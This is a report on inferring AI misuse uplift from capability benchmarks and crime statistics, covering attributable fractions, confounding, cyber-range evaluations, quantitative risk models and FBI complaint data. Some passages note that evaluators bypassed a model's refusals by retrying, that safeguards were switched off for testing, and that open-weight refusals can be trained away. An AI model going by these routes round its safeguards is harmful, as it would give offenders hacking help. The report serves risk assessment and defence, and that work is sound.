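# Inferring real-world misuse uplift from AI benchmark trends and crime statistics

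## What misuse uplift is and why two rising trends do not show it

AI systems score higher each year on tests of skills that criminals could use, such as breaking into computer networks. Over the same years, police forces and security companies have recorded more cybercrime and online fraud. AI may be causing some of this crime, but the two trends cannot show how much, if any, because they could look much the same whether AI had added a lot of crime, a little or none.

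Misuse uplift is the extra harm people cause with AI, or their extra success at a harmful task, compared with what the same people would achieve without it. AI companies and governments want to estimate it, partly because several companies' safety policies call for stronger safeguards once a model could lead to severe additional harm.

Official statements sometimes reduce this inference to a single claim. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. It also blamed cheap digital tools, closer collaboration between criminal groups, and the spread of scam centres, where hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked, defraud strangers online. These factors would increase fraud even without AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio,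 Clare and colleagues (2026) were more careful, reporting many documented cases of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Uplift is a difference, and half of it is missing

Suppose a fraudster writes his messages with a chatbot and takes $50,000 from victims in a year. If he would otherwise have written them himself and taken $45,000, the uplift is $5,000. If he would have given up without the chatbot, the uplift is the full $50,000, though his bank records would be the same in both cases.

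Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with AI, and Y₀ the outcome for the same person over the same period if AI had not been available and everything else had been the same. Uplift is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes. For someone who used AI, the missing one is Y₀, called the counterfactual. Every method of measuring uplift estimates it from a stand-in: other offenders who do not use AI, the same offenders in an earlier year, or, in a randomised trial, people assigned by chance to work without AI. A crime trend uses last year as the stand-in, which is a problem because last year differed from this one in many ways besides AI.

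Organisations also use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement from one model version to the next. Under OpenAI's usage, a rising benchmark score would be uplift by definition, even though the comparison involves no people. The word also suggests a positive effect, but Y₁ − Y₀ can be zero or negative, as when a would-be hacker trusts bad advice from a chatbot and does worse than he would have alone.

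### From capability to crime figure

For AI to raise a crime statistic, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. A model can do some task that is useful in a crime.
2. Offenders can get the model, either past its safeguards or in a version without any.
3. They adopt it.
4. They make more attempts, or succeed more often.
5. Victims lose more.
6. Someone reports the loss.

A capability benchmark, which scores AI models on a fixed set of tasks, measures the first link, and crime figures measure the last. Most of the uncertainty is in the four links between them.

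Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, described a case where an AI capability apparently did not lead to wide adoption by offenders. They expected offenders to adopt a technology if it cuts costs, lets an operation scale up, demands little skill and gets past defences. AI-written phishing, meaning fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, seemed to meet all four conditions. Yet they found little sign of adoption, and phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

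Their explanation is that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. A phishing operation also needs infrastructure and expertise, which a more fluent email doesn't provide. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes measures the wrong skill. They also allow that adoption may be slow and the increase may come later.

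The phishing data end in 2024, and offenders have had better models since. But the point about bottlenecks does not depend on the date. Even a huge improvement at one step of a crime changes little if another step still limits the crime. Crime could also rise during two years of flat benchmark scores because offenders are still learning to use existing models, so a lack of correlation would not rule out a contribution from AI.

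"More crime" at the fourth and fifth links can mean several things. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the expected yearly harm from a type of attack into four factors:

harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They use "volume uplift" for an increase in the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" for an increase in the probability of success, and "target uplift" for the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. Target uplift would show up mainly as bigger losses per success. Because the factors multiply, small gains compound. If 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000, the yearly harm is $1 million. Raising all four factors by 10% increases it to $1.46 million.

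The factors also affect different statistics. If offenders use mass-produced messages to double their attempts and the success rate halves, a company that counts blocked emails will see a 100% increase, but the number of victims will not change. If offenders pick richer targets, losses rise while the number of victims stays the same. Evidence that "attacks" rose by half is therefore weak evidence that losses did.

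*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) makes the same calculation from the victims' side. For each type of crime, it multiplies the average cost per incident by the share of people or businesses victimised and the number of potential victims, then adds up the results. AI could raise the cost or the victimisation rate, or add new types of crime, such as attacks that hide instructions in text for an AI system to read. The paper estimates the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion, which is enough to reach a threshold that some AI companies have used for catastrophic harm but too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate.

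### Other things that move the figures

A confounder is a third factor that distorts the link between a supposed cause and its supposed effect, either by influencing both or by changing alongside the cause. For example, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, the group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away internet domain names. ChatGPT had come out four months before the drop, so someone who saw only the rise of chatbots and the fall in phishing could have drawn the unexpected conclusion that AI reduces phishing.

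Freenom's closure was easy to spot, but the confounders that push crime upwards, such as the growth of scam centres, tend to be slower. An analyst would expect AI to produce the same slow upward trend. Any two series that rise over the same years will correlate, whether or not they are connected. *Principles and Guidelines* makes the same point about workplaces, where AI use and better results can appear together because keener people adopted AI or because the organisation changed something else at the same time.

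Crime statistics also depend on the reporting rate, the share of real incidents that enter a given statistic, which is low. Lukosiute and colleagues cite an estimate of about 14% from the UK's National Crime Agency, and of roughly 10% to 18% for businesses. Suppose 1,000 people suffer a fraud both last year and this year, and the share who report it rises from 10% to 12%, perhaps because banks have started sending customers to the police website. Recorded crime rises by 20%, from 100 reports to 120, with no additional crime. AI could also lower the reporting rate if better deception leaves more victims unaware of the fraud, and the statistics would then understate its effect.

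Defenders use AI as well. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that AI makes scams more effective and can also help detect them (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). If AI let scammers persuade 1,500 people a month to send money, up from 1,000, and a bank's AI system blocked a third of the payments, 1,000 would still go through. The loss figures would not show that AI had made the scammers 50% better at persuading people.

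"Without AI" is ambiguous because defenders use AI too. Misuse uplift compares offenders with AI to the same offenders without it, with defences unchanged. A crime total reflects what happens when both offenders and defenders have AI. Lukosiute and colleagues add that protection is uneven, since large firms and rich countries account for most security spending. A flat total could therefore hide growing losses among small businesses and hospitals.

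### The attributable share

Even when investigators know that offenders used AI in an incident, they still don't know whether it would have happened without AI. An incident is AI-involved if someone used AI at any point in it, whether or not AI made a difference. The attributable share, which is the fraction of incidents that would not have happened without AI, can be far smaller than the AI-involved share.

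Epidemiologists face the same problem with smoking and lung cancer, and they have a formula for it. In the version that Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, recommend, it reads:

attributable share = p × (1 − 1/R)

Here p is the share of incidents that involved AI, and R is how many times more often harm occurs with AI than without it. Suppose 840 of 1,000 incidents involved AI, so p = 0.84. If R is 2, the offenders behind those 840 incidents would have caused 420 without AI, so AI accounts for the other 420, or 42% of all incidents. If R is only 1.05, the same offenders would have caused 840/1.05 = 800 incidents without AI, so AI accounts for 40, or 4%.

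| R | Attributable share when p = 0.84 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.05 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4.5 | 65% |

So if 84% of attacks involved AI, the share attributable to AI could be anywhere from zero to 84%, even if AI prevents no crimes. The figure p mostly reflects how popular AI is. Burns Koven expects nearly all scams to use AI to some degree before long. At that point, p would be close to 1 and we could infer almost nothing about harm from it. R would also be harder to estimate, because few offenders without AI would remain for comparison.

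The formula works only if R is free of confounding. R has to compare what offenders do with AI to what the same offenders would do without it, but the ratio that is easy to calculate compares them with different offenders. Suppose there are 200 fraud crews, half of them large and half small. A large crew completes ten frauds a month and a small crew two, with or without AI, so the true R is 1. Large crews are more interested in new tools, and 80 of them use AI, compared with 20 of the small ones. The 100 crews with AI complete 840 frauds a month, and the 100 without it complete 360. A researcher who compares the two groups gets R = 2.33 and p = 0.70, and the formula gives an attributable share of 40% when the true share is zero.

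Ferguson and colleagues give a milder medical example, in which physically inactive people are more likely to have high blood pressure and, for other reasons, to get the disease. High blood pressure actually accounts for 20% of the disease in their example. Using the raw ratio of 1.83 in the formula instead of the causal ratio of 1.5 gives an estimate of 27%.

INTERPOL's multiple of 4.5 matches one that Burns Koven had presented two months earlier, along with the figures behind it. Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, took $3.2 million each on average, against $719,000 for scams with no such payments. This ratio measures money per operation, so at best it could give AI's share of losses, not of incidents. A larger problem is that it compares different gangs. Burns Koven's testimony also describes scams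 that use phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, as 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective. It is much more likely that big operations buy every kind of tool than that a kit multiplies any given gang's takings by 688.

The causation may even run the other way, with successful scammers buying AI because they have money to spend. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* points out that ignoring the direction of causation would let one calculate the risk of heart disease attributable to visiting the doctor. Many scammers also buy AI through ordinary payment channels that Chainalysis cannot see, so its comparison group includes AI users. That would tend to shrink the ratio, so 4.5 is not a safe upper limit on AI's effect either.

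R also has to describe the offenders who use AI. In a second example from Ferguson and colleagues, the risk factor multiplies disease by 1.5 in one group and by 3 in another. The average is 2 across the whole population but 2.25 among people who have the risk factor, and only 2.25 gives the correct share. If a trial finds that AI doubles what novices can do, the result does not apply to professional gangs, who may account for most of the AI-involved incidents.

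An attributable share is also easy to over-read. A scam that needed both a cloned voice and a stolen list of phone numbers counts in full towards both causes, because it would not have happened if either had been missing. Shares for several causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes for illnesses. If AI's share is 40%, the shares for other causes can still total more than 60%. An attributable share is also not the amount of crime that a particular measure would prevent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argued that better statistics cannot supply that amount, because it depends on which intervention is available and what else the intervention would cause. For example, if one company locked every offender out of its model, some of them would switch to another company's.

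## What capability benchmarks measure and how risk models turn scores into harm

The simplest tests of a model's hacking skill are question sets, usually multiple choice, on subjects such as cryptography or how known attacks work. They are cheap to run, but a model that can answer questions about breaking into a server may not be able to break into one. Murray and colleagues reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks to find ones realistic enough to build a risk model on. They rejected most, often because the benchmark was a question set or because a language model did the grading.

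Capture-the-flag tasks come closer to real hacking. The model has to exploit a weakness in a program, website or encrypted file to reach a hidden string of text, the flag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a set of 96 narrow tasks of roughly this kind. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually call for ten years' experience. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. One difficult task, building a tool to take apart a compiled program, took GPT-5.5 under eleven minutes and cost $1.73.

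These tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, the Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

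By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest range. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a route the designers did not intend. Both models got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

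The test was easier than a real break-in in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. The lack of defenders matters most for judging the models' skill, because a real company may have software and staff to detect intruders, while a model in a test range can spend five hours making conspicuous mistakes without consequence.

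The jump between two generations of model, from never finishing a cyber range to always finishing it, may come partly from how ranges work. Suppose a model has to get all 32 steps of an attack right, with no retries. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish 3% of runs. At 99%, it will finish 72%. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore turn a range from almost unsolved to mostly solved. Real attacks are also chains of steps, so what offenders can do could jump suddenly too, but nobody can infer the size of that jump from the range score.

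METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The paper found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year.

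METR's tasks are mostly software work, not attacks, and the measured pace of progress depends on which tasks are in the set. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it moved to a larger task set in January 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the method had not changed.

Time horizons may also be shorter outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because Naam calculated them by converting scores on a general capability index into time horizons. The internal work was also research rather than crime, though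 a criminal operation is probably at least as messy as a research project.

### Why a score says little about offenders

Offenders' access to models matters for crime, and the models they can use are often weaker than the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to partners in critical industries because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In the company's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Offenders can rephrase a refused request and try again, so the refusal rate does not measure how many of them give up.

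They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer cannot monitor private copies or ban their users, and users can often remove the refusals with further training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the AI Security Institute got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the Institute's narrow tasks and from almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and well behind the strongest closed American models. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models as capable as Astra would arrive by around the middle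 of 2027. The Institute warns against assuming the lag will stay the same, because closed models made unusually large jumps in 2026.

The lagging models can be very cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but someone attacking thousands of poorly defended targets may care more about price than about the last few steps of a difficult range. A chart of the highest score each month doesn't show this difference in price.

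A benchmark also can't measure further progress once a model reaches the maximum score. SecurityWeek reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and found two previously unknown flaws in a separate test on newer ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian company noze, says the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. An analyst's chart would level off at 100% on the old test or drop sharply after a switch to the new one, even though the model was the same. Some tests can still register improvement. On FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

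Many crimes don't require expert technical skill. A thief who buys stolen passwords can log in without exploiting any flaw, and a romance scammer mostly needs time and victims. These offenders may have gained a lot from a cheap translation tool several years ago, and may gain nothing from a model that scores 20 points higher on an expert hacking test.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 2025 critique of cyber evaluations was based on this gap. They argued that a capability score is only one part of risk, and that an assessment also has to consider whether offenders would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it. They tried this approach on language models used as hacking assistants. The models usually complied with requests but gave only moderately accurate help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, partly because such an assistant offered offenders little operational advantage.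 They wanted evaluators to study how real attackers behave and to include economic measures, such as the cost of an attack.

The finding about accuracy is outdated because it describes models from before The Last Ones and Zero Energy. The argument about adoption and damage has held up much better, because none of the tests in this section measures either one.

### Scores as early warning

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that evaluators can test a model before its release, while crime figures appear only after people have become victims. OpenAI used its preliminary tests of Astra in this way. Its safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. The early results were strong enough that OpenAI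 could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, which meant adding safeguards before release.

The same reasoning makes the open-weight lag useful. The AI Security Institute treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results.

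This is a good reason to keep running the tests, and it does not conflict with the critique. Preparing for an attack requires only a plausible estimate of what attackers could soon do, while estimating misuse uplift also requires knowing what they will do and how much of it they would have done without AI. The warning can also come late. The speed of progress surprised even the Institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and only about eight months separated the first success on The Last Ones from the Zero Energy report.

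### Breaking an attack into steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) summarises a Google DeepMind framework that ties test results more closely to real attacks. The DeepMind researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to identify typical attacks. They divided each attack into the stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard list from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, which are steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

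Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $4,000 to find a way in and $300 to write a convincing email. If AI halves the cost of finding a way in, the attacker saves $2,000, but if it makes the email free, he saves only $300. This is the bottleneck argument from the phishing case, and it explains why a benchmark for the expensive step is more useful than one for the cheap step. Estimating harm from these savings also requires estimating what attackers do with the money and time they save.

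Murray and colleagues try to estimate harm from benchmark scores. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the risk it creates. Aviation regulators limit the risk itself. In the United States, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. The methodology paper describes how to produce a comparable figure for AI, and their separate cyber paper applies the method to nine types of attack. Swanda, who co-wrote the critique of cyber evaluations, is also an author of the cyber paper.

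The risk models begin with a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. In one scenario, an organised criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Across the scenarios, the attackers range from amateurs to the best state hacking units.

The researchers then estimate the baseline, the yearly harm from that scenario without useful AI, by multiplying the four factors introduced earlier. To estimate the probability of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the steps' probabilities. The figures come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and one outside expert reviews each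 baseline.

Benchmark tasks then serve as markers of AI capability. The cyber paper uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to report them. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. An AI system's position on the scale is the hardest of these tasks it can solve.

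For each marker, an expert then answers a question such as how many attackers would attempt this attack if they had an AI that could solve this task. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in the range. They then discussed their answers as a group and revised them.

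Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the researchers instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, with five prompts that each described a different imaginary expert.

The last step is a simulation that picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to get a spread of possible yearly harm. Each run uses only one expert because people who expect a large effect on one factor may expect it on others too. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes neither the number of attackers nor the number of attempts each one makes, and another thinks it triples both. They predict 1 and 9 times the baseline number of attacks, which average 5. Averaging their answers for each factor first would give 2 × 2 = 4.

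### Volume uplift and a worked example

Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as:

volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) / (attackers without AI × attempts per attacker without AI)

In the earlier example, 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $10,000 of damage per success. If AI brings in 30 new attackers and raises everyone's attempts to 60 a year, total attempts rise from 5,000 to 7,800, so volume uplift is 7,800 / 5,000 = 1.56.

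Now suppose the attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 20%, which multiply to the original 2%. AI raises the first to 60% and the second to 25% but leaves the third unchanged. The overall rate becomes 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3%, an efficacy uplift of 1.5. If damage per success stays the same, yearly harm rises by a factor of 1.56 × 1.5 = 2.34, from $1 million to $2.34 million.

The researchers calculate each factor's share of the increase from the logarithms of the multipliers because logarithms, unlike the multipliers, can be added together. Here the multipliers are 1.3 for attackers, 1.2 for attempts and 1.5 for success, so the shares are 31%, 21% and 48%.

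The volume formula fails for crimes that nobody attempted before AI, because it then divides by zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. Their models are therefore no use for assessing entirely new kinds of attack, which may cause some of AI's worst damage.

### Results by scenario

The cyber paper treats an AI system from October 2025 as the state of the art. At that point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and the best BountyBench score was 12.5%. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with such a system than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the direction of each change in harm is more useful than its size.

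| Scenario | Expected harm with October 2025 AI | Main changes in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing by amateurs | Up, the largest rise | Many more attacks, better success rate |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Up | Many more attacks, no better success rate |
| Stealing and selling network access | Up | Better success rate, partly offset by another factor |
| Overloading websites with traffic | Up | Better success rate, partly offset by another factor |
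| Ransomware against small firms | Up | More attackers, more successful attacks |
| Ransomware against large firms | Down | Lower estimated ransom payments |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Up | Better success rate |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Up | Better success rate, but little help yet with sophisticated exploits |
| Espionage by top state units | Down | All four factors fall |

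The researchers also modelled an AI that could solve the hardest marker task on each benchmark, and expected harm rose further. No single factor drove the increases across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, and the explanations the language model generated for this included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. The results gave no clear sign that AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones or, in the case of ransomware, that it lets gangs move up from attacking small firms to attacking large ones.

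The two falls are odd. It is possible that bad AI advice slows down elite hackers, which is the reason the language model gave. But Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, in how it stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, with an average of 24. The language model then estimates that with AI the most likely value rises to 12, with a range of 8 to 20 and an average of 13. The most likely value has gone up by 20%, but the average has almost halved because the new range leaves out the small chance of a very high value. So falls in modelled harm are weak evidence that AI makes any kind of crime less harmful.

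### Which inputs are data and which are judgement

The benchmark scores are data that anyone with the same model and enough computing power can check. The baselines combine data with expert judgment. Some of their figures come from real counts of attacks and losses, and have all the problems of those counts. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so good data on how often a particular step succeeds are scarce, and experts often had to fill in or correct the numbers.

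The model relies on judgement to link benchmark scores to risk factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a score to a change in any of these factors. The model's estimate of uplift depends on this link, so the simulation cannot make the estimate more reliable than the guesses used as inputs. It can usefully show how far those guesses disagree.

The language model's estimates differed greatly from the human experts'. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the only one both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together, so halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. The experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than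 ten times the language model's. Agreement would have been only weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts could all be wrong. One expert estimated harm-relevant activity with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

The benchmarks are especially weak evidence for the phishing result, which showed the largest increase of the nine. Neither benchmark tests persuasion or any other form of social engineering, so the language model had to estimate from hacking puzzles how much better an AI would make amateurs at deceiving people. The justification it gave, that AI can write personalised emails and gather information about targets, is plausible but does not depend on the benchmark score.

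Several choices made before the estimation also affect the results. The researchers included only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so "seven out of nine" applies to those scenarios and not to cybercrime in general. They also assumed that every attacker has full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out new kinds of attack lowers them. The language model's caution probably lowers them too.

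The risk models are also already out of date, because the AI systems available to the public by late 2026 were far ahead of those of October 2025. The estimates for an AI that solves the hardest tasks are therefore probably the more relevant ones. They are also the least certain, since the human experts' estimates of quantities spread further apart as the marker tasks got harder.

Explicit numbers make it possible to show that a risk model is wrong. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues gives the example of a model that predicts ten times the damage while real yearly losses show no effect. The model's builders would then look for the mistake. Even poor statistics should reveal a tenfold rise in ransomware losses among small firms, but they could easily miss a 20% rise.

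## Police complaints, victim surveys and the baseline of losses

The most prominent official count of cybercrime comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where victims report online crime to the FBI. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024.

Victims file complaints voluntarily, describing what happened and stating any loss. FBI analysts then review complaints "as appropriate", so they may not examine every one. They assign a complaint a single crime type, such as investment fraud, and set an adjusted loss. They remove duplicate losses where they can, and may change a complaint's type or loss as an investigation proceeds. Lukosiute and colleagues note that only about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved a loss.

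The loss figures can be too low or too high. Reported ransomware losses in 2025 were $32 million across 3,611 complaints, or about $9,000 each. That total leaves out lost business, staff time and the cost of hiring outside help. Some companies give no figure, and the count excludes attacks that companies report directly to FBI field offices. By contrast, the $1.4 billion attributed to scams that offer to recover stolen money may include what the same victims lost in the original scams.

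A few very large losses can also move a total. Oregon reported $546 million in cryptocurrency losses, more than twice as much as neighbouring Washington, from less than half as many complaints.

The categories also change. In 2025 the FBI added charity fraud as a crime type, and turned crimes against children from a crime type into a label that can accompany any type. Some jumps in the figures have no stated cause. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by more than a third. A change in how people file these complaints or how the FBI records them is more likely than a seventeenfold rise in older victims.

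### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The 2025 report was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of all complaints) with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) is typical in treating these as crimes that offenders committed with AI.

The FBI's definition is much looser. After choosing a crime type, the FBI adds "AI Related" as a descriptor, or tracking label, when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This doesn't require evidence that the offender used AI.

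The label therefore misses every case where the victim did not know that AI was involved. Someone who receives a fluent email from a fake supplier cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The label can also include scams carried out without any AI, because a complaint may mention AI when the victim wrongly assumes that a caller's voice was cloned, or when a fake fund promised profits from an "AI trading bot".

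The breakdown by crime type fits this problem:

| Crime type | Share of complaints labelled AI-related | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 6.0% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 2.7% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Fake technical support | 1.2% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
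| Phishing and spoofing | 0.4% | $1,100 | $12,800 |

These percentages probably reflect what victims notice and mention more than what offenders use. The label is rarest in the two crimes that depend most on written messages, even though writing messages is one of the easiest criminal uses of a chatbot. It is most common in investment fraud, where scammers use fake celebrity videos and where AI may also be part of the sales pitch.

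The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 71% of AI-related losses but 41% of all losses, so the gap is not evidence that AI doubles what scammers take. Within investment fraud the gap shrinks to 22%, and for romance fraud and fake technical support the AI-related complaints involve smaller losses than average. The gap is large for phishing, but that may be because people who lose more write longer accounts, with more chances to mention AI.

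The FBI also compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion of investment losses overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the data cannot support it, because the gap would look the same if the other scams had involved no AI.

The tables are also inconsistent. Each complaint has only one crime type, so the AI-related complaints across all types should add up to 22,364, but they add up to 13,496. The crime types for all complaints also fall short, adding up to 768,452 out of just over a million. This may be because many complaints never get a published type, though that explanation does not fit the AI figures well, since the FBI adds the AI label only after choosing a type. The FBI also gives two figures for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 in one table and 8,712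 in another. The percentages and averages above are therefore rough.

The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet. The 2026 figure will provide a second point, but it will be hard to interpret. As with a change in the reporting rate, the count would rise if more victims mentioned AI, even if offenders used it no more than before. Publicity about AI scams, including the FBI's own warnings, could easily lead more victims to do so.

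### How one company multiplied an AI count

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, mostly from technology companies. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like an increase of about twenty-twofold over 2024.

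Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that these reports concerned possible abuse material that Amazon had detected in data for training AI models. They contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

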